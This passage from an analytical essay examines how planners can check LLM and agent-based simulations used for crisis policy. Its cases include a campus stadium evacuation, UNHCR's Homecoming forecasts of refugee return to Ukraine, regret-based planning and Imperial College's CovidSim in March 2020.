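The strong test checks whether a single mix of men and women explains all the averages. Suppose men rate one claim 2, women rate it 4, and the average is 3. The population would then have to be half women. If men rate the next claim 1, women rate it 5, and the average is 1.4, the population would have to be a tenth women. Both averages pass the weak test, but they cannot come from the same population. Only 19 of the 96 combinations passed the strong test.

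Some of the failures may be less serious than they sound. GPT-5-mini's ratings for men and women differed by only about 0.1 points on abortion, so an average could fall outside the range between them by a trivial amount. Some passes also mean little. On one topic, the ratings from Amazon's Titan model were consistent with any mix from all men to all women, which suggests that they were too noisy for the model to fail the test.

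Neumann and colleagues also checked the models against common sense. Men and women should agree that a claim such as "a circle is round" is harmless, and surveys suggest that they should differ on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 40 claims with human ratings fixed this problem completely and made the agents look more like the human data, but they also contradicted themselves more, with the share of weak tests passed falling from 44% to 19%.

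The strong test could be stricter for crisis planning, because the modeller knows the mix of residents from the census. If 40% of a town's residents live in families with small children, and a language model predicts that 60% of them and 30% of everyone else would leave, it should predict that 42% of the town would leave. A prediction of 70% for the whole town would be inconsistent with the group predictions. Passing would show only that the predictions are consistent, since they could all be too high.

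### A campus emergency

People who have worked through similar events can notice what a modeller has left out. They compare the simulation with something they know, so this check differs from rating believability. *Modeling Population Movements under Uncertainty at the Border in Humanitarian Crises* (2023) describes a shelter-planning tool for which field staff helped design the simulated stages of a border crossing. The range of each slider was based on past experience of plausible values. The tool also leads decision-makers through a sensitivity analysis.

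Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, give a much fuller account of such a review. From May 2024 to August 2025, they worked with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five of its staff. The team had never routinely used simulations. It usually improved the previous year's plan through discussion.

The staff were worried about misinformation during emergencies, so the researchers first simulated 100 students who read a lockdown announcement online and passed on their own versions of it. The team agreed that the subject was important but doubted that anyone could check the result, because much of the real communication happens in private chat groups and they could rarely obtain social media data from earlier emergencies. They switched to the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which is held every year in a stadium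 where anyone can watch the crowd.

The next version had 500 simulated students in a simplified stadium. The staff asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp, and about aisles, volunteers and the wording of the announcement. The researchers added these and increased the number of agents to 3,000. In this version, crowds heading for distant exits collided well before reaching them, which helped the team see where volunteers would be most useful. The team used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for the ceremony in May 2025.

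The researchers then watched the real ceremony. More than half of the people there were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion was near the family seats, where students went to find their parents. In the simulation the volunteers had trained with, all the guests were students acting on their own.

The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families who tried to stay together. GPT-4.1 generated their decisions and messages, and hand-written rules controlled their movement through the stadium. In June the staff compared the simulation with the ceremony, and one of them said the simulated exit "mirrored the 20 minutes" that everyone had observed.

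In August the team tested changes to the plan for severe weather and for a bomb threat, and measured the time until 80% of the agents had left. Moving the volunteers made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in severe weather, and also helped in a bomb threat unless the bomb was near that exit. A staff member suggested another exit behind the stage, but it was slower in the simulation, so the team dropped the idea.

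The university adopted the two changes that the team had the authority to make. It now trains volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one place, and it has separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The new exit, which had the strongest numerical result, went to a feasibility review.

This is a good example of how to find missing parts of a simulation, but the evidence that the simulation is accurate is limited. The researchers added the families after watching the ceremony in May and then compared the simulation with the same ceremony, so the match is closer to calibration than to validation. Comparing the simulation with the next ceremony would be a proper test. Nobody has observed the stadium in a real emergency, and Li and colleagues say that they did not test whether the changes make people safer. They also did not compare their agents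 with a rule-based model, which needs less computation and might have found the same bottlenecks.

### What to do with a scenario that nobody can check

Li and colleagues call the team's requirement a "validation filter". Applied strictly, it would rule out simulations of the events planners have least experience with. The researchers themselves doubt that the approach would transfer easily to national security strategy or online misinformation, which lack a routine event to observe. A mass flight of people across a closed border also lacks one. The university dropped the simulation but must still decide what to say in a lockdown.

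One proposal is to build trust in a simulation with a routine event, then extend that trust to unfamiliar ones. This is a convincing description of how officials come to accept a simulation, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because trust can grow faster than the evidence. A calm exit from a stadium tests the simulation's assumptions about the width of the aisles, the number of people and their wish to find their families, but not about what people do when they are afraid or whether they believe the announcement.

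A more careful planner would decide separately whether to trust each part of the simulation. For a border crisis, the planner can use ordinary holiday traffic to measure how many people an hour the guards can process, a limit that will still apply in a war, but not to predict how many families will come. For an AI labour shock, the planner can use records of past factory closures to check the simulation's estimate of how long dismissed workers take to find jobs, but not its estimate of how quickly firms will adopt AI. The planner can then use the simulation's figures for the tested parts and try a wide range of values for the rest.

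Planners can still explore a scenario that fails the filter, as long as they do not use the simulation's totals to choose between budgets. I think this rule is better than refusing to simulate such events, but it depends on officials remembering, when they see a precise number, which parts of the simulation anyone has tested.

### Forecasts scored while the crisis unfolds

Once a crisis starts, evidence about it arrives daily. Before the crisis or in its first hours, modellers can register forecasts of things that will soon be observable, such as how the first arrivals divide between camps. Someone outside the team keeps the forecasts and scores them against the evidence as it arrives.

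Suppose fighting reaches a town 60 kilometres from both the river camp and the hill camp. The distance rule predicts an even split, and the relatives rule predicts that two-thirds will go to the river. Of the first 300 people to register, 190 are at the river and 110 in the hills. The ARD is 0.27 for the distance rule and 0.07 for the relatives rule, so the agency should lean towards the relatives rule before it orders most of its tents. But if the 300 people are 60 families of five, the agency has seen only 60 decisions. If each family were equally likely to choose either camp, a result at least this lopsided towards the river would occur about 3% of the time.

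The largest exercise of this kind began in April 2020, when a forecast hub in the United States started collecting predictions of COVID-19 deaths from more than 90 research groups and scoring them against the deaths that followed. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, examined 27 models that had submitted forecasts consistently. About two-thirds beat a naive baseline, and a combination of all the groups' forecasts was the most reliable. Errors in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead were three to five times larger than in those made one week ahead.

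Early scores are a better guide to a simulation's accuracy next week than next season. The first refugees may differ from later ones, because people with cars and relatives abroad can leave sooner. If the agency acts on a forecast, its actions can change the outcome, so it is best to include some indicators that it cannot easily influence, such as family size.

A planner can run most of these checks before a crisis. They test different things, so several weak results do not add up to one strong one.

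| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believability ratings | The agents behave in ways that seem plausible | How many people would really do each thing |
| Testing each part | The tested parts work and agree with outside evidence | Whether they work together, and what is missing |
| Several patterns at once | The rule survives where some rivals fail | Whether an untried rule would match as well |
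| Holding out a crisis or policy | The model coped with one change of conditions | Whether it would cope with a different change |
| Language model trained on earlier text | The agents did not remember the outcome | How accurate a newer language model would be |
| Comparing independent models | The result does not depend on one team's choices | Mistakes that the models share |
| Sensitivity analysis | The forecast holds across the settings tried | Wider ranges and missing mechanisms |
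| Logical consistency | The agents' answers do not contradict one another | Whether the answers are true |
| Review by experienced people | The model includes what they know to be important | Whatever is outside their experience |
| Early forecasts, scored | The model is accurate so far in this crisis | Later stages, and purchases made before the scores |

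## Planning across scenarios with the UN refugee agency's return forecasts for Ukraine

An agency can check its forecasts within days once refugees start crossing a border. When it plans for the end of a war, it can't wait to check them, because homes take years to repair and should be ready when people come back. UNHCR therefore forecasts how many Ukrainian refugees would return under several possible outcomes of the war. It uses Homecoming, an agent-based model it developed with Brunel University of London, where Flee was also developed. *Methodological Evolution and Knowledge Management in a Displacement Modelling Project* (Harbach, Suleimenova and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and its history. The team built Homecoming from scratch because refugees considering return have more time, and weigh more things, than people fleeing a battle.

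### How a simulated household decides

Homecoming can run with one agent for every refugee. The modellers use surveys and official statistics to give each agent an age, a sex, a home region and other traits, and group the agents into households. The map has 26 European host countries, the 24 regions of Ukraine, Crimea and the city of Kyiv. A typical run covers two or three years.

Once a month, each household compares the place where it lives with all the others. Every place gets a score:

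score = base + (W₁ × F₁ + … + W₇ × F₇) + overrides

The seven factors F are safety, job prospects, living standards, education, healthcare, utilities and social ties. Each runs from 0 to 5, which puts casualty counts and economic growth on the same scale. A group of experts agreed on the weights W, which set how much each factor matters. The base is a starting value that every place has. The overrides cover special cases, such as the risk of conscription for men of military age, or a place so dangerous that its attractions stop counting. A household moves only if another place scores higher than staying, and the score for staying also reflects inertia and legal status.

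In this example with invented numbers, a mother and her parents live in a German city and are thinking about their home town in central Ukraine. The base is the same in both places, so I leave it out.

| Factor | Weight | German city | Home town, war goes on | Home town, after a ceasefire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Job prospects | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Living standards | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
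| Education | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilities | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Social ties | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Score** | | **57** | **37** | **56** |

Suppose inertia adds 2 points to staying, for a total of 59. The family stays in Germany during the war and after a ceasefire. Then its temporary protection expires. This EU status lets Ukrainians live and work in member states, and Homecoming represents its loss by lowering the host country's safety rating. If Germany's rating drops from 5 to 4, staying scores 54 and the family goes home. But if the experts had given social ties a weight of 2 instead of 3, staying would score 52 and the home town 51, so the family would remain in Germany.

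The weights clearly matter a great deal. Harbach and colleagues tested how sensitive the results are to them but do not list the weights, and they cannot yet release the code because of the war. The project keeps a much better record internally, in a shared wiki that links each assumption to its source, grades the evidence and notes which ones people dispute. An advisory board drawn from UNHCR, the Ukrainian government, EU institutions, development banks and universities also met every two or three months to question the model. Several of these bodies have a stake in how many people return, so it would be useful if outsiders could see the disputed assumptions too.

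The rules for behaviour come from UNHCR's repeated surveys of what refugees intend to do, according to Brunel University of London's *Brunel Computer Science Researchers' Refugee Return Forecasting Model*. Intentions are a rough guide to actions. The OECD's *Understanding intentions to return and actual returns* analyses interviews with 747 Ukrainians abroad in August 2022. By June 2023, 44% of those who had not planned to stay abroad, or were unsure, had gone back to Ukraine, as had 15% of those who had planned to stay.

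The forecasts don't use a language model to simulate refugees. Harbach and colleagues think an AI-based approach might never have become a working policy tool, because the results had to be explained and personal data protected.

### Five scenarios and the first forecast

The first results appeared in July 2025 in UNHCR's *Forecasting Refugee Return to Ukraine Amid Ongoing War and Uncertainty* (2025). The agency defined five scenarios:

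- Ukraine wins back all its occupied territory by the end of 2026.
- Fighting dies down by the end of 2025 in a fragile peace, and Russia keeps control of the territory it occupies.
- Large-scale fighting stops by the end of 2025 along a frozen front line, but there is no settlement.
- The war goes on until the end of 2028.
- The war ends on Russia's terms, after Russia has captured much more territory by the end of 2026.

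In the model, 266,000 refugees returned over three years if the war went on. Under the fragile peace, 2,802,500 returned, or 64% of the 4,383,800 refugees in the EU and Moldova at the start of the simulation.

UNHCR published detailed results only for the fragile peace scenario, in which 38% of returnees settle in a different region from the one they left. The Dnipropetrovsk region, close to the front, receives 1.08 million people, although only 409,000 of the refugees came from there. UNHCR counts returnees as needing housing if they settle in a new region, or if their old home is damaged, missing or in unknown condition. Based on its percentages, about 1.5 million returnees would need housing.

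### What has happened since

Neither the fragile peace nor the frozen front line had come about by the end of 2025. Civilian casualties that year were 31% higher than in 2024, according to UNHCR's *Ukraine situation* (2026). The war was still going on in early December 2026, when American, European and Ukrainian officials were preparing for peace talks (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). The previous round, in Abu Dhabi in November, produced a prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, and the Kremlin had no plans for another round that year (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026).

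The forecast of 2.8 million cannot be judged right or wrong yet, because the condition it assumes has not occurred. The forecast for a continuing war, which works out at about 89,000 returns a year, can be tested at least in part.

The published records are too coarse to test the return forecasts. UNHCR estimates that 1.4 million refugees have returned since February 2022 and stayed for at least three months. It gave the same figure in March and May 2026, but it rounds to the nearest 100,000, and a year of returns at the forecast rate could easily be too small to change the total. Neither the July 2025 brief nor Harbach and colleagues compare a forecast with recorded returns. A yearly count of returns would be enough to start testing, if the same three-month rule were applied to the simulated refugees.

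The modellers could also use the 1.4 million figure for a hindcast. They would start Homecoming in spring 2022, feed in the real course of the war, and see whether about 1.4 million simulated refugees return. The experts who set the weights already know that number, so a match would be weaker evidence than a correct advance forecast, though a failure would still be informative. UNHCR thinks the model could be adapted to other countries. Syria, where refugees began returning in large numbers after the Assad government fell in December 2024, would be a harder test.

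The condition for one forecast did come true. When the team expected Russia to step up its attacks on the power grid, it hurriedly switched Homecoming from simulating refugees' return to simulating people leaving their homes. The formula already had a factor for utilities, which probably helped. But the rules for behaviour came from surveys about returning, and people who have stayed in Ukraine through years of war may weigh the factors differently. They may also lack the money to go: the OECD cites a 2025 survey in which about one in five Ukrainian women wanted to move abroad but could not afford it. None of the seven factors covers the cost of moving, though inertia may account for some of its effect.

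The attacks did occur, and UNHCR reports that widespread power cuts disrupted heating and water during one of the coldest winters in recent years. Harbach and colleagues give no figures from the displacement forecast, so readers cannot check it against what happened.

Even with the figures, the check would be difficult. UNHCR put the number of people displaced inside Ukraine at 3.7 million at the end of 2025. Its *Lives on Hold 7* (2026), published in July, gives over 3.8 million, and its *Internally Displaced Persons in Ukraine* gives 3,646,000 for late August. Each figure is the total displaced at one time, so if 200,000 people left unheated flats in January and went home in April, comparing the December and August totals would not reveal it. The agency would need a count of new departures by month and region, and a forecast in the same form.

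### How the forecast changed in ten months

In May 2026 the agency published new results in UNHCR's *Transitioning from Temporary Protection* (2026). The scenarios now take effect at the end of 2026 and the simulation runs to the end of 2029. Subtracting the refugees who remain from those at the start gives the number of returns from the EU and Moldova:

| Scenario | July 2025 forecast | May 2026 forecast |
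| --- | --- | --- |
| War goes on | 266,000 | about 30,000 |
| Fragile peace | 2,802,500 | about 1,940,000 |
| Ukrainian victory | – | about 2,980,000 |

The forecast for a fragile peace fell by about 860,000 people, or 31%. The forecast for a continuing war fell by almost 90%, before anyone had scored the original forecast. The starting population was about 4.38 million both times. Brunel mentions newer data, revised rules for behaviour, and outside technical and scientific reviews. Running the old rules on the new data would show how much each change contributed.

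The picture for individual countries changed even more. These are the shares of refugees who return under the fragile peace:

| Host country | July 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moldova | 81% | 66% |
| Czechia | 75% | 49% |
| Spain | 74% | 43% |
| Germany | 66% | 33% |
| Poland | 43% | 47% |
| EU and Moldova together | 64% | 44% |

In the first forecast, refugees in Germany were much more likely to go home than refugees in Poland, but the second forecast reversed this. A German ministry planning school places for a fragile peace would have expected 409,000 Ukrainians to remain under the first forecast and 789,000 under the second. The explanations also changed on employment abroad, which UNHCR named in July 2025 as one of the most significant influences on return. The OECD chapter, using later runs, describes its role as more limited than people often assume.

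The second version may well be better, and modellers should revise their models after outside review. But the uncertainty within a single scenario is at least as large as the difference between the versions, and that difference is much larger than a reader would guess from a figure as precise as 2,802,500.

A simple baseline, the share of refugees who say they plan or hope to return, comes close to the forecast totals. In UNHCR's survey of summer 2024, 61% of refugees planned or hoped to return one day, and the first forecast had 64% returning under the fragile peace. By the end of 2025 the share who hoped or intended to return was 49%, and the second forecast had 44%. The match may be partly a coincidence, since people who hope to return one day do not all do so within three years. Still, a planner who needed only the total for a fragile peace could have come close to the forecast by multiplying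 the survey share by the number of refugees. Any extra value from Homecoming would have to come from the other scenarios, the timing and the breakdown by region, all of which are harder to check.

### A forecast without probabilities

The choice of scenario changed the forecast more than the revision of the model did. The gap between war and fragile peace was about 2.5 million people in the first forecast and 1.9 million in the second. Under fragile peace, the totals in the two versions differed by less than 0.9 million. Better data on refugees' jobs or homes would narrow the difference between versions, but the difference between scenarios depends on whether the war ends, which Homecoming takes as an input.

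UNHCR attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. It calls them "not predictive" and describes their common starting date as a technical assumption. In 2025 it also said that choosing the fragile peace scenario for its detailed results did not mean endorsing it. This caution is understandable, because a UN agency that gave a 40% probability to a peace with Russian control of Ukrainian territory would be drawn into the negotiations.

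The condition is easy to lose when people repeat the numbers. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *UNHCR records decrease in intentions of Ukrainian refugees to return to Ukraine* (2026), the agency's representative in Ukraine, Bernadette Castel-Hollingsworth, said that between 2.3 and 3.5 million refugees could return, depending on how the war ends. Those figures match the fragile peace and Ukrainian victory scenarios in the later forecast, scaled up to the whole of Europe. She also said that returns in 2026 would remain very low without a ceasefire. Without the condition, the range of 2.3 to 3.5 million leaves out what has actually happened since.

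Other organisations do rank their scenarios. The humanitarian analysis group ACAPS brought together 46 experts in Kyiv in February 2026 for *Ukraine scenarios 2026* (2026), which lists three futures in order of probability, with continued war first. The ranking is useful, but it doesn't show how probable each scenario is. The most likely of three could have a probability of 90% or only 34%.

### Choosing a plan by its largest regret

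Planners call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of the outcomes. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for it called robust decision making. They start with a plan that officials are considering, whereas the usual approach starts with a prediction and finds the best plan for it. They run the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the combinations in which the plan does badly, change the plan to cope with those, and test it again. They wait until the end to ask whether the remaining dangers are likely enough to justify paying for more protection.

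A common measure in this work is regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the scenario that occurred. Suppose an agency must decide now how many places to prepare for returning refugees. Each place costs 1 unit, and each returnee without one costs 3 units in emergency shelter and hardship. Suppose also that 0.3 million people return if the war continues and 2.8 million if there is peace. The costs are invented, and the example assumes every returnee needs a place, although on UNHCR's figures only about half would.

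If the agency prepares 0.3 million places and 2.8 million people return, it pays 0.3 million units for the places and 7.5 million for the 2.5 million people without one. The total is 7.8 million. With 2.8 million places it would have paid 2.8 million, so its regret is 5.0 million. The same calculation for three plans gives, in millions of units:

| Places prepared | Cost if war goes on | Cost if peace comes | Regret if war goes on | Regret if peace comes | Largest regret |
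| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 million | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 million | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 million | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

An agency that wants to keep its largest regret small would prepare about 2.0 million places. That plan does tolerably in both scenarios, though it isn't the best plan for either.

The revision of Homecoming hardly affects this choice. The May 2026 figures run from 30,000 returns if the war continues to 2.98 million after a Ukrainian victory, and the plan with the smallest maximum regret is still about 2.0 million places. This is partly luck, because the low end of the range fell while the new victory scenario raised the high end.

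The cost of leaving someone without a place matters more. If the agency set it at 10 units instead of 3, the best plan by this rule would be 2.55 million places. No simulation can supply this cost, because it depends on how much the agency thinks it should spend to spare a family a winter without a home.

### Can a planner avoid probabilities?

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, would object that the agency has only hidden its probabilities. Consider the expected cost, which is the average of the two costs weighted by how likely each scenario is. One extra place costs 1 unit for certain and saves 3 if peace comes. It is worth preparing if the chance of peace is more than one in three, and so is every other place up to 2.8 million. The expected costs, in millions of units, are:

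| Chance of peace | 0.3 million places | 2.0 million places | 2.8 million places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 33% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Preparing 2.8 million places has a lower expected cost than preparing 0.3 million once peace is more than one-third likely. Preparing 2.0 million has the lowest expected cost only when the chance is exactly one-third, and then it ties with the other two. Someone who chooses it is either acting as if the chance were one-third or paying extra for no good reason. More generally, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned probabilities, whether or not they state them.

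Choosing which scenarios to list also involves a hidden judgement about how likely they are. Adding one in which all 4.4 million refugees return raises the plan with the smallest maximum regret from 2.0 million places to about 3.0 million, however unlikely that scenario is. If the agency leaves the scenario out, it is in effect judging the probability to be close to zero. I think this is the most serious weakness of choosing by regret alone.

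Defenders of robust decision making can reply that the agency may have no single probability to use. Suppose its experts give estimates between 20% and 60% and cannot agree. If the agency prepares 0.3 million places, its expected cost could be up to 2.0 million units above that of the best plan. The excess is at most 1.0 million units with 2.8 million places and about 0.7 million with 2.0 million places. Preparing 2.0 million places is then a reasonable hedge against choosing the wrong expert. Savage's conditions are also disputed, because many thoughtful people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain.

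Lempert and colleagues also use probabilities, but only at the end. Officials who would never agree on the chance of peace may be able to agree on whether it is above or below one-third. If everyone thinks it is below 20%, the agency should prepare for a continuing war and spend the money elsewhere. If the experts fall on both sides of one-third, the agency knows which disagreement matters. An ordered list of scenarios, like the one from ACAPS, would not show whether the probability is above or below one-third. Even if its three scenarios covered every possibility, the two less likely ones could have any combined probability up to two-thirds.

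In practice, the Bayesian and the robust planner will often choose similar plans, because real costs are rarely as simple as in the example. If each additional person without a place costs more than the last, as happens when shelters overflow and local services break down, a middle plan can also have the lowest expected cost.

### Plans that can change later

In the example, the agency has to decide everything at once. Suppose it can instead prepare 0.3 million places now and pay 0.2 units per place for the land, permits and contracts it would need to build another 2.5 million later. These cost 0.5 million units in total. If the war goes on, the agency's regret is that 0.5 million. If peace comes, it builds the rest at 1 unit each and its regret is again 0.5 million, compared with 1.7 million for the middle plan.

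Places take time to build, and each person who returns before theirs is ready adds 3 units, so the flexible plan stops being the better one if more than 400,000 people return early. The forecasts disagree about when people will return. In July 2025 UNHCR expected returns to increase gradually, with a marked rise after March 2027. The OECD chapter puts most returns within the first year after hostilities end, and Castel-Hollingsworth said the same from experience of other crises. For a planner choosing between building now and building later, the timing of returns may matter more than the total number.

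Funding limits all these plans. UNHCR received 44% of the $803 million it needed for its work on Ukraine in 2025. With its partners, it has repaired over 55,000 homes since July 2022, far short of two million places.

Some decisions can be made without predicting how the war will go. Temporary protection in the EU runs until March 2027, and governments have to decide what replaces it. In the May 2026 forecast, 4.36 million refugees remain in the EU and Moldova at the end of 2029 if the war goes on, 2.45 million under a fragile peace and 1.41 million after a Ukrainian victory. The first version of Homecoming projected 1.58 million under a fragile peace. In all of these results, well over a million people still need a legal right to stay.

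In its May report, UNHCR asks governments not to end temporary protection abruptly, and to open longer-term residence permits to people who cannot qualify through work. About 40% of the refugees who remain live in households of older people or with a single adult, and that share is similar whether the war continues or a fragile peace begins. The recommended form of protection differs between the two scenarios, with another limited extension if the war goes on and a temporary bridging status across the EU if there is peace.

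Deciding how many homes to build in Dnipropetrovsk is much riskier. The figure of 1.08 million returnees comes from one scenario in one version of the model, and the region could be on the Russian side of the front line if the war ends on Russia's terms. A cautious ministry could start with repairs in regions that receive many returnees in every scenario, and wait for the first returns before committing the rest of its funds.

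## Risks of building policy on models that cannot be checked

A ministry planning for returning refugees can repair some homes and wait to see who comes, but in March 2020 the British government had only days to choose a response to COVID-19. Its evidence included results from a simulated population. This is the best-documented case of a government acting on such a model before anyone could check it.

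### CovidSim in March 2020

A team at Imperial College London first built the model, now called CovidSim, to plan for pandemic flu. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for the new virus. It used census data, class sizes and commuting distances to assign simulated people to homes, schools and workplaces. In the model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

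The modellers assumed how many people would follow each rule and how much their contacts would fall, rather than having the agents decide. For example, they assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate, cutting their contacts outside the home by 75%, and that half of households would quarantine when a member fell ill. They also assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

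| Policy in Great Britain | Projected deaths |
| --- | --- |
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining households, distancing by over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Distancing by everyone, isolation, quarantine and closed schools | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The range in the last row depends on how many intensive-care cases the government waits for before it closes schools and orders distancing. The figure of 250,000 comes from *COVID-19*, Imperial College London's announcement of the results.

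Ferguson and colleagues published the report on 16 March. That day the prime minister asked people to stop non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. The team had already been giving the government results, including a table dated 2 March, Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020). Ministers also had other models and other advice, so nobody can say exactly how much this one influenced their decisions.

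The headline figure of 510,000 did not need a simulated population. A standard formula gives z, the share of people who eventually catch a disease that nobody tries to stop:

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

If each case infects 2.4 people at the start, 88% of the population catches the virus. In a population of about 65 million, if 0.9% of those infected die, that is about 515,000 deaths. The simulation was useful for comparing policies, because their effects depend on where people meet and which rules they follow.

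### What a later test found

A team from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, and several universities later tested how much CovidSim's results depend on its inputs. According to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, the researchers talked to the Imperial team, then picked 60 important inputs out of 940 and varied them by up to 20%. They then focused on the 19 that mattered most and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined all the measures in the last row of the table, the combination closest to what Britain did.

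The results varied two to three times as much as the inputs, in relative terms. In the first scenario, the original report had projected 8,700 deaths, but the new runs averaged almost double that, and some gave five or six times as many. Three inputs explained about half of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. Modellers had little evidence about the last two in March 2020, because both depend on how people behave.

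In the first scenario, Britain's recorded deaths were well above even this wider range. The second scenario, with a more infectious virus and later closures, also failed to match the record. In both, the simulated epidemic started too late. The researchers had varied the model's inputs but not its structure, so their range, like the error bars discussed earlier, did not account for errors in that structure.

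Ferguson and colleagues were comparing policies and had not claimed to predict the death count for the coming months. The test also provides little evidence about the 510,000 figure, because it covered only scenarios with strong measures.

Nobody can check the forecast of 510,000 deaths against what happened. It applied only if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely, since people would change their behaviour even without orders, and the lockdown then removed any chance of observing it. Later estimates have the same problem. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* compares what happened in 11 countries with a modelled epidemic that nobody observed.

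One of the team's forecasts can be checked against the outcome. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, reports that Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the restrictions in place. The restrictions stayed, and the official count passed 20,000 a month later. Some commentators had treated the 20,000 figure as a retreat from 510,000, but the two figures assumed different policies.

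### How a number becomes a decision

Ferguson and colleagues set the share of infected people who die at 0.9% and said it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling their projection of 510,000 deaths in proportion gives a range of roughly 230,000 to 790,000. But a single number is much easier to repeat in a meeting than a range, and the announcement quoted Ferguson as offering "concrete estimates" of the threat. UNHCR's forecast of 2,802,500 returning Ukrainians had the same problem.

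An official who remembered only the total would have missed the more reliable result, which was the comparison between policies. Ferguson and colleagues found that this comparison hardly changed when they varied R from 2.0 to 2.6 and the death rate from 0.25% to 1%.

A political choice can also look like a technical finding. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. Yet in their summary they called suppression, which means driving the epidemic down and keeping it down, "the preferred policy option" for countries able to achieve it. Preferring it requires weighing the deaths it prevents against perhaps 18 months of restrictions. Many people would make the same choice, but the model does not include how much weight to give each side, just as Homecoming could not determine how bad it is to leave a family without a place.

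Choosing which policies to simulate is also partly political. The 2 March table covers mass gatherings, schools, isolation, quarantine and distancing by people over 65. It has no column for distancing by everyone, although the team considered this essential for suppression two weeks later. A minister who saw only the first table could not have compared that option with the others.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that building policy on models that cannot be checked moves authority from elected officials to modelling teams and whoever commissions them. Legislators and residents who cannot examine a model have to defer to it. If the policy then does harm, the developer, the commissioning body and the minister can each blame the others.

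### Simulated refugees in place of real ones

In 2025 the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research presented two talking avatars. Amina plays a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes software agents that collect surveys, reports, news and folklore about each group, and a language model that draws on this collection to answer questions. Aid workers could question Amina about needs in the camp, and mediators could practise negotiating with Abdalla.

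Albrecht asked the avatar Amina 20 questions from four real surveys and counted 16 answers as correct, or 80%. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and the test has no baseline. Amina's collection did not include the four surveys, but the underlying language model may have been trained on them. A single avatar also gives only one answer to each question, while an aid agency needs to know what share of a camp would give each answer. If 60% of families lack clean water and Amina says she does too, her answer is correct but does not help the agency decide how many wells to dig.

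Albrecht recommends the avatars as an addition to surveys. But the paper also suggests using them in place of older methods where the risk is high, and using Amina's quick answers to make a case to donors about which groups to prioritise. It recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur approve an avatar like Amina, although it credits none for making her.

Aid workers, mediators and development experts tried the avatars at a workshop in May 2025, and many objected. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their stories. Others said that refugees are "very capable of speaking for themselves in real life", or feared that the avatars would play down suffering and reinforce biases. The fear about biases is reasonable, because language models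 stereotype groups. Some participants, though, thought the avatars could help staff examine their own assumptions before meeting refugees. The press covered the project that summer, and 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* noted the irony that the UN regards dehumanisation as a major problem for refugees.

Avatars could replace surveys of real people without anyone deciding that they should. Surveying a camp takes staff, interpreters and weeks of work, while an avatar answers immediately, so an agency short of money might skip one survey, then another. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes the same risk for public consultations and notes that there is no shared standard for deciding when a simulated public is representative enough.

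A simulated person can also narrow a discussion. In May 2026, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab invited people to talk to four AI characters from the year 2040 and examine objects from their backpacks. *Many futures, many voices* (2026) reports that the objects started the richest conversations, while the characters' answers sometimes felt too specific and left less room for other views.

### Models that feed other models

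Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation enters an official record, later modellers can end up calibrating against it, even if everyone regards it as provisional. Suppose a ministry's first simulation has 30% of a region fleeing, and the ministry puts that figure in its contingency plan. A second team then adjusts its model until it also gives 30%. The two models appear to agree, but the second adds no evidence that the figure is right.

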